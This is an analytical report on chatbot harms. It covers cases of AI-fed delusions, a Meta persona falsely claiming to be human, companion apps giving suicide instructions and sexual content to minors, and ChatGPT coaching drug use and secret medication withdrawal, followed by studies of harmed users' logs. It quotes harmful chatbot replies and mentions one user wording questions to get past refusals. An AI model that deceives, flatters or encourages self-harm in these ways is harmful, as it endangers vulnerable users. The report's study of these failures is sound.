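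The lawsuit, as quoted by Fortune (2026), alleges that "no self-harm detection was triggered" and that no human ever intervened. This doesn't necessarily contradict Google, because a model can give a hotline number without any classifier flagging the conversation. The family's lawyer was less definite in an interview, saying it was unclear whether the most alarming conversations had reached Google's reviewers. Google's internal records should settle this. They matter beyond this case because the suit, like the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada, raises the question of what a company should do when a user describes a plan for mass violence.

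In May 2026 Google asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that the claims are about what the chatbot wrote, not how Google designed it, and so raise difficult free-speech questions, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026).

### Claiming to be a person

Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old from Port St. Lucie, Florida, had diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. His father, Kent, said he had previously used ChatGPT without any problem, Al-Sibai reports on the news site Futurism. Kent told the television station WPTV that his son was using it to work on a dystopian novel about corporations that take over the world through AI, and that he wanted to build a bot that would mimic the human soul. Alexander called the chatbot Juliet and filled notebooks with their messages. He came to believe that Juliet was conscious, and then that OpenAI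 had killed her.

Taylor therefore came to the chatbot with a serious illness and many elements of his belief, including the villainous company. His transcripts show that ChatGPT went beyond playing along with a love story. Al-Sibai quotes it as writing, "You should want blood. You're not wrong." Schizophrenia could explain why he thought a company had murdered someone who never existed, but not why a general assistant approved of revenge.

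On 25 April 2025, Alexander picked up a knife and told his father that he meant to die. Kent Taylor called the police and warned them that his son was suicidal. While Alexander waited outside, he wrote to ChatGPT that he was dying that day and wanted to talk to Juliet. It offered crisis counselling resources only after that message, according to the entertainment site Suggest. Alexander ran at the officers with the knife, and they shot him dead. His father also blames the police, saying they sent no crisis team and did not try to calm the situation. OpenAI told The New York Times, which first reported the death, that it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might unintentionally reinforce harmful behaviour.

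Taylor named his chatbot, but the one Thongbue Wongbandue talked to already had a name, a young woman's picture and a flirtatious manner, all supplied by Meta. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, had access to the complete transcript. At about a thousand words, it is the shortest conversation among these cases and the easiest to interpret.

Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the focus he needed to cook. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away. Apart from his family, his main social contact was through Facebook, where he messaged friends in Thailand late at night.

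His first message to "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona on Facebook Messenger, was the letter "T". He then addressed Billie as a sister and invited her to visit. The chatbot replied by asking whether he was "hinting something more" than a sisterly sleepover. He told it that he had had a stroke and was confused, and he never asked for romance. When the chatbot wrote that it had feelings for him beyond sisterly love, he suggested that they meet first. It offered to come that weekend, and he said he could visit her instead. He repeatedly asked whether Billie was real. The chatbot replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It gave him an address in New York and a door code.

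On 25 March 2025 his wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip. Linda hid his phone, and the family called the police, who said they couldn't stop him. That evening he hurried off in the dark to catch a train, fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why its chatbots may tell users that they are real people. It said only that Billie "is not Kendall Jenner", the celebrity who had promoted an earlier version. Meta had labelled the messages as AI-generated in a line at the top of the chat and put "AI" in small type under Billie's name. But Billie's first few messages pushed the line off the screen, and a blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared beside the picture. Meta's internal rules for chatbot behaviour, which Reuters read, did not restrict chatbots from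 claiming to be human or proposing to meet. Four months after the death, Meta's personas told a Reuters reporter that they were real, and Billie suggested a date at a real rooftop bar.

Wongbandue was probably deceived rather than deluded. A delusion persists despite contrary evidence, whereas he had doubts, asked whether the chatbot, Billie, was real and was told that she was. His confusion made him easier to fool and may have led him to overlook the labels identifying Billie as an AI. His family couldn't correct the belief because they learned about Billie only after his fall. His daughter Julie thinks an honest answer would probably have deterred him from going. The fall was an accident, but the transcript shows that the idea of a woman waiting in New York came from the chatbot. Among these cases, this is the clearest example of a chatbot creating a false belief.

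### How some beliefs ended

Some users have described their own episodes. Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, began using ChatGPT in 2024 for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025 he asked it about the theory that reality is a simulation, according to *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), a New York Times report republished by The Star. He had no history of mental illness that might cause a break with reality, according to Longreads (2025).

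ChatGPT applied the theory to him personally, telling him, "This world wasn't built for you. It was built to contain you." It called him one of the "Breakers", souls placed inside false systems to wake others, and suggested that he abandon friends and family and alter his medication, according to eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink*. When he asked whether he could fly if he believed it with his whole soul, it told him he would not fall.

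The technology writer John Gruber (2025) objects to how the Times framed the story. He accepts that ChatGPT fed Torres's paranoia and delusions, but sees "zero evidence" that it caused them. The objection is partly fair, since nobody can know what Torres would have believed that month without ChatGPT. But "fed" may be too weak if he asked about a well-known idea from philosophy and film, and ChatGPT was the first to tell him that he was among the chosen.

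Torres stopped believing in the simulation after he asked follow-up questions, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*. But The New York Times reported that he was still talking to ChatGPT, which had supported that belief, and that he now thought the chatbot was sentient and saw it as his mission to protect its morality.

Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old entrepreneur in Ontario, did consult another source. He had used ChatGPT for emails and work tasks for nearly two years, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in his suit against OpenAI. Then, over 21 days, "an otherwise perfectly sane man became convinced that he was a real-life superhero", according to the Times's summary, reproduced by Longreads. He thought he had an untapped genius for mathematics. The Times analysed the long chat itself, as FlowingData (2025) notes, so the account doesn't rely only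 on his lawsuit. OpenAI said it was reviewing the filings in this group of suits.

Brooks described his discovery to Gemini, which told him that it was almost certainly false, the Times reported. He then began to lose his belief in it. Gemini may have responded differently from ChatGPT because Brooks presented the claim in a new conversation, while ChatGPT's context window was full of earlier messages that treated the discovery as real. This is more likely than Gemini being the more sceptical product, since it later spent weeks sustaining Gavalas's delusion.

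Anthony Tan, a 26-year-old software developer in Toronto, also came to believe that he was living in a simulation. He blames ChatGPT, which he told CBC News had "insidiously crept" into his mind. He stopped eating, began to doubt that the people around him were real and spent three weeks in a psychiatric ward. Treatment, regular meals and time away from the chatbot could each have helped him recover, but it isn't clear from his account which of them did.

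Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, says such cases are rare and more likely in people with existing mental health problems, though they can occur in others. According to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, he typically sees them in people who use chatbots for hours on end, often going without human company, sleep or even food. Lack of sleep can bring on or worsen psychotic symptoms, so some of the harm may come from the hours people spend with a chatbot, regardless of what it writes.

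## Sexual conversations, abuse and dangerous health advice

In the following cases, the harm did not depend on users believing anything strange about the chatbot. They received sexual messages they hadn't asked for, sudden abuse, or advice on drugs and medicines that no careful doctor would have given. Where the company's own rules forbade these replies, training or moderation failed, but stricter enforcement would not have prevented replies that the rules allowed.

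### Replika and Nomi

Luka, a San Francisco company, released Replika in 2017 as an artificial friend and later sold erotic role-play as part of a paid subscription. In January 2023 Samantha Cole reported in Vice that people who wanted only a friend were getting sexual messages, some of them aggressive. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (2025), Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi searched 35,105 negative reviews of the app and found about 800 that described such behaviour. Some reviewers wrote that it continued after they told the chatbot to stop. The 800 are about 2% of the negative reviews, which is weak evidence of how common the behaviour was among all users, and there are no transcripts to check the reviews against.

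The sexual content was within Luka's rules, since the company sold it, but Luka had no reliable way to keep it from people who hadn't chosen it.

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited the risk to children and emotionally fragile people, and noted that the app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. Within days, users everywhere found that their Replikas rejected sexual advances. Many thought of the chatbot as a partner and described the change as a bereavement or a rejection. Moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services. In March Luka restored erotic role-play for people who had joined before 1 February, and its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, acknowledged that the sudden change had hurt them. In this second episode, users were distressed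 because Luka changed the rules overnight after they had built a relationship with the chatbot, not because a reply broke a rule.

Nomi, a companion app from Glimpse AI, has fewer limits. In early 2025 MIT Technology Review published the conversations of Al Nowatzki, a podcaster who was not suicidal but tests chatbots by pushing role-play to extremes. His Nomi persona told him to kill himself and gave him instructions, and a second persona later sent him unprompted messages encouraging suicide. When he reported this, a representative replied that the company did not want to "censor" the AI's language and thoughts. The company told the magazine that simply blocking sensitive topics has severe consequences because some users need to talk about them. That is a fair objection to ending every conversation about suicide, but it doesn't justify giving instructions.

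Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney also tested Nomi that spring and reported in The Conversation that it took part in role-play of child sexual abuse and complied with requests for help with violence. Both testers steered their conversations deliberately, so their results show where limits were missing, not what an ordinary user would encounter. Glimpse AI's defence of Nowatzki's chats suggests that the company considered them broadly consistent with its approach. Its founder, Alex Cardinell, has said the app is for adults only, but Ciriello needed only a false birth date to get in.

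### Sexual role-play with minors on Character.AI

Character.AI openly allowed teenagers to use its service. The Colorado girl who confided in Hero also had sexual exchanges with other personas, and Megan Garcia's complaint quotes sexual messages between her son, Sewell Setzer, and several chatbots. The company said he had used an editing feature to rewrite some of the chatbots' replies, and that the most graphic lines were his. Its server records could confirm this. Even if they do, the software still continued a sexual scene after a 14-year-old had made it explicit.

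In December 2024 two Texas families sued Character.AI. One alleged that their daughter had started using the app at nine and had encountered sexual content far too mature for her age. The company declined to discuss the litigation but said it was building a separate model for teenagers. The advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative tested the service the following year. Adult researchers using accounts registered to children spent 50 hours talking with 50 personas and counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes. Of these, 296 involved grooming or sexual exploitation. The groups campaign for tighter regulation and chose the personas and categories themselves, so the rate is not an estimate of what a typical child would encounter. Character.AI said that the groups had not consulted it and that it couldn't comment on the design of the tests.

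Character.AI's policy banned graphic descriptions of sexual acts, so the most explicit replies broke it, but it did not cover many of the others. An adult persona can tell a 13-year-old that it loves her, ask her to keep the relationship secret and describe a kiss without using any word that a filter for graphic content would catch. Meta's internal rules expressly allowed romantic talk with children until Reuters asked about them in 2025. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s, so it no longer had to decide how romantic those chats could be.

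### Sudden hostility from general assistants

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. It ran on an OpenAI model and sometimes called itself Sydney, an internal code name. In a two-hour conversation, it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and he should leave his wife. It compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its hidden instructions, "my rules are more important than not harming you".

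Microsoft explained that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it tended to mirror the tone of the questions. Both points fit Roose's transcript, since he had asked it at length about its darker wishes. Microsoft had no rule on conversation length before then. It introduced a limit of five turns, which it gradually raised. Sydney's system prompt, which Microsoft confirmed as genuine, required replies to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". The insults broke these instructions. It is less clear whether the declaration of love did, since it was engaging.

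In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was asking Gemini homework questions about the problems of older adults. After a long run of ordinary answers, it addressed him as "human", called him a burden on society and wrote, "Please die." The conversation was public, so anyone could read his earlier questions. They were mild, so mirroring can't explain the message. Reddy said it frightened him for more than a day. His sister, who was with him, worried about what it might have done to someone alone and already thinking of suicide.

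Google acknowledged that the response had violated its policies and said it had acted to prevent similar ones. It explained that language models sometimes give "non-sensical" responses, but that explanation is weak because the message was coherent. More likely, the model learned from pretraining text that contained plenty of contempt for humanity, some of it in stories about hostile machines, and fine-tuning made such responses rare but not impossible. Google did not say why its classifiers failed to block the message.

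### The eating-disorder helpline's chatbot

To avoid unexpected replies from the chatbot Tessa, researchers led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft at Washington University in St. Louis wrote its replies in advance as a short course on body image. In a randomised trial with 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, those who used Tessa worried less about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered the chatbot on its website and planned to keep it after closing its human-staffed helpline in 2023.

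In May that year Sharon Maxwell, an activist who has had an eating disorder, tried Tessa and published screenshots in which it recommended that she lose weight, count calories and measure her body. Such tips are common in diet advice but can worsen an eating disorder. NEDA at first doubted her account, then took Tessa down within a day or so.

The advice came from a software upgrade. Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added a feature that generated answers to questions outside the script. Its chief executive said that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA said that nobody had told it about the change and that it would never have agreed. The advice went against the programme's purpose, but the two organisations had not agreed on any rule for generated answers. The trial had tested a version that couldn't have written those replies.

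### A student's questions about drugs

Sam Nelson, a psychology student from San Jose, California, was 18 when he first asked ChatGPT about a drug, in November 2023. He wanted to know how much to take without overdosing. ChatGPT refused to answer and told him to see a health professional. He wrote, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and closed the tab. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, later gave 18 months of his logs to SFGATE, which published *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026).

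The logs show Nelson's anxiety, depression and increasingly heavy drug use, alongside homework and computer problems. They also show that ChatGPT went from refusing to recommending specific amounts of drugs and suggesting playlists to go with them. After one long session, it told him that his plan to take more next time showed "good harm reduction instincts". Nelson sometimes worded his questions to get past a refusal, but ChatGPT gave this praise after he had openly stated what he meant to do.

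On 17 May 2025, a friend using Nelson's account described an enormous overdose. ChatGPT called it a life-threatening emergency and urged them to get help. Over the next ten hours, as more questions came from the account, it gradually returned to giving advice on using drugs. When Nelson reported a worrying symptom and asked it to leave out the dangers because "I don't want to worry", it told him the symptom was normal. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would have refused to answer without discussing the dangers, and would have said the worry was justified. ChatGPT's reply is one of the clearest examples of sycophancy in the public record, because it gave Nelson the reassurance he asked for in place of medical information.

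At the end of that month Nelson told his mother about his drug and alcohol use, and she took him to a clinic. Shortly after midnight that night, he asked ChatGPT whether one substance would relieve the nausea caused by another. Turner-Scott found him dead, aged 19, on 31 May.

His parents sued in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) quotes their complaint that the chatbot "actively recommended" the mixture. According to their lawyers' press release, Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, the chatbot gave no basic warning that the mix could be fatal and recommended an amount unprompted. In the chat log, however, Nelson raised the idea of taking the second drug, and ChatGPT told him that the combination was dangerous. It then suggested an amount anyway, on condition that he hadn't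 taken certain other substances. The toxicology report showed that he had taken one of them.

So Nelson did not follow the advice exactly, and following it might not have killed him. Smolin objects that he would never have recommended any amount. A doctor would also have asked what else Nelson had taken that night before saying more, whereas ChatGPT stated a condition and left an already intoxicated young man to apply it.

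OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. In CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, the company says that Nelson used a version that is no longer available, that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care", and that OpenAI has strengthened the safeguards with help from clinicians.

Many of the replies broke OpenAI's rules. The version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) published seven weeks before Nelson died tells models to offer medical information "without providing definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional". In conversations about mental health, it also tells them not to normalise harmful behaviour or recommend specific medication. OpenAI had reason to expect breaches. SFGATE reports that on the company's own test of health conversations, the model version Nelson used scored 32% on realistic cases and 0% on hard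 ones. A score of 32% is poor for a product that people were already consulting about their health. However, the test marks answers against a list of criteria, so the score doesn't mean that two in three answers were dangerous.

Rob Eleveld, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, told the same reporters that there is "zero chance" of general models ever being safe for medical questions, because their training data includes so much rubbish from the internet. The reply of 17 May counts against that explanation. ChatGPT recognised the overdose at once and responded correctly, but it did not keep to that response consistently over ten hours.

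The rules also had a gap. Doctors who treat drug users often practise harm reduction, which means helping people who won't stop to run fewer risks. US law lets doctors counsel these patients even about illegal drugs, but the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) notes that malpractice standards don't apply to algorithms and that no court has defined what a reasonable AI system should do. The chatbot's refusal in 2023 complied with the rules but left Nelson without any safety information. Its later replies used the language of harm reduction to help him plan his drug use.

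### A woman who stopped her epilepsy medication

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had had epilepsy since youth. Around 2021 her drugs began to fail and she had seizures almost daily. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* that she went on disability leave from Amazon and mostly stayed at home for fear of having a seizure in public. She remained close to her parents in China. She began using ChatGPT in 2023 and told it she saw it "as a friend". By 2025 she and ChatGPT were exchanging about 1,500 messages a week.

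This is the best documented of the health cases because The New York Times read all of her transcripts, more than 270,000 messages. Well before the final weeks, she had asked ChatGPT whether the two of them could cut her antidepressant pills without telling the doctor. It answered, "yes, you can absolutely do that", and called this a recognised form of "self-initiated dosage adjustment". Several medical professionals told the Times they had never heard the term.

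A new drug eventually brought the seizures under control but made it harder for her to find words. Amazon laid her off in late 2025, and she had a few months to find another job or risk having to leave the country. She was afraid she would fail interviews because of her speech. In January 2026, she asked ChatGPT about taking less of the drug.

Cara (2026) describes what followed in *A Woman Asked ChatGPT How to Get Off Her Seizure Meds*, drawing largely on a complaint by the woman's parents. ChatGPT sometimes told her to talk to her doctor, but it also drew up a schedule for stopping the drug completely within weeks and encouraged her to continue when she had doubts. Before an appointment on 29 January, it advised her not to mention the plan. When she declined a blood test that would have revealed it, ChatGPT praised her "very robust avoidance strategy". By 10 February she had stopped the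 drug and was reporting exhaustion, trouble speaking and possible seizures. ChatGPT attributed these to withdrawal and said that in most cases the brain recovers and becomes clearer than before.

She died about two days later. Doctors consulted for the Times report, republished in The Straits Times as *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), said the reduction was unsafe and could trigger seizures. The official cause was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a diagnosis given when an examination finds no other cause of death. It also happens to people who take their medicine, but uncontrolled seizures are the main known risk factor, and she had stopped taking a drug that had controlled hers. The causal link is therefore stronger than in most of the suicide cases. It remains uncertain whether she would have stopped the drug without ChatGPT. She had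 a powerful reason of her own to stop, but she also had an appointment at which a doctor might have talked her out of it.

The schedule plainly broke the rule on medical advice, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) kept in its October version, about three months before these chats. The *Model Spec* also tells models to avoid advice that "if improper could result in immediate physical harm". That wording fits a gradual withdrawal badly, because no single day's reduction looks like an emergency. The rule on medical advice also calls for a short disclaimer or a referral where appropriate, and ChatGPT gave some. The rule does not cover a user who is hiding a plan from the doctor the disclaimer refers her to.

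OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called her story "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said that it involved an early version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. That is true, but OpenAI withdrew the model, GPT-4o, on 13 February 2026, the day before a family friend found her body, so the company was still offering it throughout the weeks in question. The flattering update of April 2025 cannot be to blame either, because OpenAI had reversed it nine months before she asked about her medication and a month before Nelson's death.

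In late October 2025, a rumour spread that ChatGPT would no longer discuss medical matters, after OpenAI reworded its usage policy. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports that the company denied any change in the chatbot's behaviour. The policy governs what users may do with the product, and the earlier version also contained a warning about advice that requires a licence. Rewording it would not have altered the replies Wan received.

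A third suit, filed in 2026, concerns a man who survived a near-fatal blood clot in the lungs. According to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, ChatGPT first told him to see a doctor, but in later conversations it dropped that advice, suggested treatments and encouraged him to ignore friends and relatives who wanted him to get help. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), apparently the filing in this case, quotes a message telling him that his "careful recliner-based micro-recovery" was buying his future. These are allegations, and OpenAI's general position, given in the Nelson case, is that ChatGPT does not replace medical care.

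In all three accounts, the chatbot first refers the user to a doctor and later gives detailed guidance in place of a doctor's. The Social Media Victims Law Center represents all three plaintiffs and may look for clients whose chats fit that pattern. But journalists read Nelson's and Wan's logs themselves and found that in both, the chatbot gave sound warnings but did not keep them up.

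## What the conversation logs of harmed users show

Journalists who read Sam Nelson's and Bowen Wan's logs published the exchanges that mattered most. To learn what is typical of such conversations, researchers have to apply the same definitions to every message from many people. Moore and colleagues did this with the transcripts of their 19 users, all of whom had reported psychological harm from a chatbot. The transcripts contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations have 14 messages or fewer, and the longest has 5,067.

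### Nineteen people and 28 labels

Most participants came from a support group for people who feel that a chatbot harmed them. Others came through media contacts, and some had already appeared in widely read news stories. Allan Brooks, who had believed he had made a mathematical discovery, helped the researchers find participants. The study therefore overlaps with the press cases and can't independently confirm them.

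Nine of the 19 logs contain a new pseudoscientific theory, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine contain discussions of AI sentience. Six users developed rituals, for example a set greeting to check that the chatbot was still "theirs". One participant died by suicide. The researchers know which chatbot model 11 people used, and ten of them mostly used GPT-4o.

Moore and colleagues wrote 28 codes, each defining one thing a message might contain, such as a chatbot's claim to have feelings or a user's statement of loneliness. They based some on the logs and others on psychiatric questionnaires. A language model scored each message from 0 to 10 on each code, and a score of at least 7 or 9, depending on the code, counted as a match.

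To check the labels, human raters read 560 messages, 20 for each code. Agreement among three raters was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and agreement between the model judge and the human majority was 0.57. Most of the model judge's errors were matches that the humans did not find. The humans disagreed with 116 of its 299 matches, while it missed only eight of the 191 that they found. Among 280 messages drawn at random, it found 49 matches and the humans found 25. The study's percentages are therefore more likely to be too high than too low. Some codes are also much less reliable than others.

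| What the message contains | Average share of that speaker's messages | Model judge's matches that raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| User expresses a delusional belief | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusional belief | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
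| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

The estimates in the right-hand column are only rough because there are so few messages per code. The figure for sentience looks reliable, but the one for grand significance may be far too high.

The shares are averages across participants, so each person counts equally however much they wrote. Pooling all the messages would give more weight to the longest logs, one of which accounts for 31% of the total. Pooling barely changes the share of user messages that expressed a delusional belief, which becomes 15.3%. But it raises the share of messages in which the chatbots expressed romantic interest from 9.1% to about 22%, so some of the longest logs must be heavily romantic.

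The chatbots endorsed delusions at almost twice the rate at which users expressed them. Part of that gap may arise because chatbot messages are usually longer, and so more likely to include a sentence that counts as an endorsement. But the content is often hard to excuse. One chatbot wrote, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." In another conversation, a participant cited articles and the opinions of people they knew as evidence against AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the participant that they were in danger for having discovered something others wanted to suppress.

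Moore and colleagues also report sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages, but that total includes encouragement and restating what the user has said, which good therapists also do. They found "signs of delusions" in more than 45% of all messages. That category includes mystical talk and a chatbot's false claims about its abilities, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly half the messages expressed a delusion.

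Moore attributes the tone to the companies, saying that chatbots "are trained to be overly enthusiastic" (Stanford University, 2026). The logs show the enthusiasm but contain nothing about training. The analysis also omits some of what users saw. When a user asks ChatGPT to regenerate a reply or edits an earlier message, the export keeps both versions as branches, and the researchers had to choose one to analyse. If a user rejected a sceptical reply and asked for another, the analysis would usually have omitted the sceptical one.

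### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

The researchers took more care with messages about suicide and violence, with two of them reading every user message that the model judge had flagged. They kept 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal or self-harming thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for thoughts of violence against others. A few participants wrote most of these messages. Three sent five or more of the suicidal ones, and two sent five or more of the violent ones.

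For each of these messages, the researchers looked at what the chatbot wrote within the next three messages. After suicidal messages, it acknowledged the painful feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The statistical method lowers these percentages slightly by adding two notional cases at the background rate, so the underlying counts are probably 47, 40 and 7 of the 69. The categories can overlap, because a chatbot can sympathise and give a crisis number in the same reply. In some cases the chatbot neither discouraged self-harm nor encouraged it, and in many of these it may only have sympathised.

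The replies to violent messages were worse. The chatbot validated the user's anger in 59.6% of cases, discouraged violence in 16.7%, and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%, or about 28 of the 82. One passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, probably by repeating the discouragement rate by mistake, but the paper's chart and Moore and colleagues' later summary both give 33.3%.

A more serious problem is that the researchers checked all the users' messages in these two groups by hand but relied on the model judge for the replies. In the rating exercise, humans confirmed only three of ten messages flagged as facilitating self-harm and three of ten flagged as facilitating violence. One false match was a mystical passage about resurrection that may have had nothing to do with the user's own death. Flags are probably more accurate right after a user has mentioned suicide or killing,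 because an encouraging reply is easier to recognise there. Even so, the true rates could be well below 9.9% and 33.3%. Checking the replies to the 151 messages by hand would show whether they are.

In at least one of the violent exchanges, the chatbot clearly encouraged violence. A user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and, if he still wanted to "burn them", do it with her beside him.

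### Romance, sentience and longer conversations

When the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it was after other messages. When the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the remainder was more than 50% longer.

These estimates come from a separate regression for each code:

log(messages remaining) = *a* + *b* × (code present) + *c* × (fraction of the conversation completed)

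The code is 1 if the message matches and 0 if it doesn't. *e* to the power of *b* is the ratio of the remaining length with the code to the remaining length without it, at the same relative position in a conversation.

The words "at the same relative position" make the result much weaker than it sounds. The halfway point leaves ten messages to go in a conversation of 20, but a hundred in one of 200. A code that appears mainly in the longer conversation will therefore get a high *b*, even if people declare their love only after hours of talking. The regression shows that romance and claims of sentience are associated with long conversations, but not whether the extra length came before or after them.

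Differences between people could produce the same result. A lonely user might write more, and more affectionately, whatever the chatbot replied. The researchers accounted for the similarity between messages from the same person, but this widens the margin of error without removing the differences between users. A fairer comparison would take one user's conversations that reached, say, twenty messages and check whether those with a declaration of love by then went on longer than those without. This comparison still wouldn't account for the user's mood on the day.

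Moore and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that these topics could either promote heavy use or result from it. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they write that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations".

The same study found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was "7.4x more likely" to do so within the next three messages. This must be a ratio of odds, because the pooled rate implies that the chatbot expressed romantic interest in about half of all three-message stretches anyway, and a probability of one half can't rise sevenfold. Part of the 7.4 also reflects that some logs were more romantic than others, since the figure compares romantic moments with an average over all 19 people, some of whom seldom or never flirted with a chatbot.

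### Who kept the delusion going

When a user and a chatbot share a delusion, the chatbot might only be echoing a belief that would have developed anyway, or each might be strengthening the other's statements. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using the same 19 people's logs.

In their model, every delusional message makes further delusional messages more likely, and this influence fades with each turn. There are four such influences: user on chatbot, chatbot on user, and each on its own later messages. The researchers estimated how strong each influence was and how long it took to fade by half. When they removed the chatbot's influence on the user, the model fitted the logs significantly worse. But with 390,000 messages, even a weak influence would be statistically significant, so the sizes of the influences are more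 informative.

A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but this effect faded by half in less than half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but faded more slowly, so after about two turns it was the stronger of the two. The chatbot's effect on itself lasted longest, with a half-life of about two and a half turns. New delusional messages often arrived before the effect of earlier ones had faded, so it built up. In about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, its own earlier statements had raised the odds of another delusional message more than sevenfold.

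Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after a push. The comparison fits because the chatbot's context window includes its own earlier messages. It also complicates the usual explanation that sycophancy causes delusional spirals. If the chatbot were only flattering the user, it would drop the delusion when the user did, but a chatbot that stays consistent with its earlier statements may bring it up again.

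If the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's next messages better than the user's own history does, the chatbot may be influencing the user. But something else could be driving both sides' messages. Two days of work on a physics theory will fill both sides' messages with the theory, and a user who hasn't slept may become more delusional for reasons outside the chat. The model judge is also given the three preceding messages when it labels a new one, so a delusional message may make the next three more likely to get the same label. Mehta and colleagues don't claim to have proved causation. An experiment would prove it, but trying to induce delusions like these would be unethical.

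The labels also record what people wrote, not how firmly they believed it. Some users seem to have begun with role-play or fiction and gradually come to believe it, with no single message marking the change. Interviews can help. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) asked nine people who say they went through such a spiral how it developed, though the interviewees had to reconstruct it from memory.

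### Screenshots from companion apps

Companion apps have left a much larger public record because their users post screenshots. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) draws on 35,390 excerpts from screenshots that 10,149 users posted to the main Replika forum on Reddit over the six years to March 2023. Two researchers read a random sample of 2,000 excerpts to develop a list of 13 harmful behaviours, and GPT-4o labelled the rest.

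Researchers judged 10,371 excerpts of conversations with Replika, or 29.3% of those they studied, to contain harmful behaviour. Harassment and violence made up 34.3% of these, and the largest part of that category was unwanted or otherwise improper sexual messages. Another 25.9% were what the researchers call relational transgressions, in which the chatbot ignored the user's feelings, tried to control or manipulate them, or claimed to have been unfaithful. False information accounted for 18.7%, verbal abuse and hate for 9.4%, substance abuse and self-harm for 7.4%, and privacy violations for 4.1%. The chatbot encouraged or trivialised suicide or self-harm in 304 replies, under 1% of all the excerpts. In one exchange, paraphrased for privacy, Replika asked a user about treating themselves the next day, the user answered "die", and Replika told them to enjoy the moment.

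The 29.3% figure is a poor measure of how often Replika misbehaved. People post what is funny, touching or shocking, and in one popular challenge users gave their Replika an imaginary weapon to see what it would do. The definition of harm is also very broad and includes a chatbot saying that the French Open is a golf tournament. GPT-4o also seems to have labeled content as harmful more readily than the researchers, who found harm in only 22.7% of their random sample.

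The way Zhang and colleagues assign responsibility is more useful than the total. They classify the chatbot's role by who started the harmful behaviour and whether the chatbot took part in it directly. A chatbot that makes an unwanted sexual advance is a perpetrator, and one that raises a harmful idea for the user to carry out is an instigator. If the user starts the behaviour, the chatbot is a facilitator when it actively helps and an enabler when it only approves. Moore's codes cover what each message contains but not who introduced the idea, which the families and the companies dispute in many of the lawsuits.

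Other screenshots suggest why users become attached. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) draws on more than 30,000 exchanges posted in online forums and describes companion chatbots that adapt to the user's emotions from one turn to the next. This can feel like being understood, but it is a concern when the user is in despair.

### Conversations from people who did not report harm

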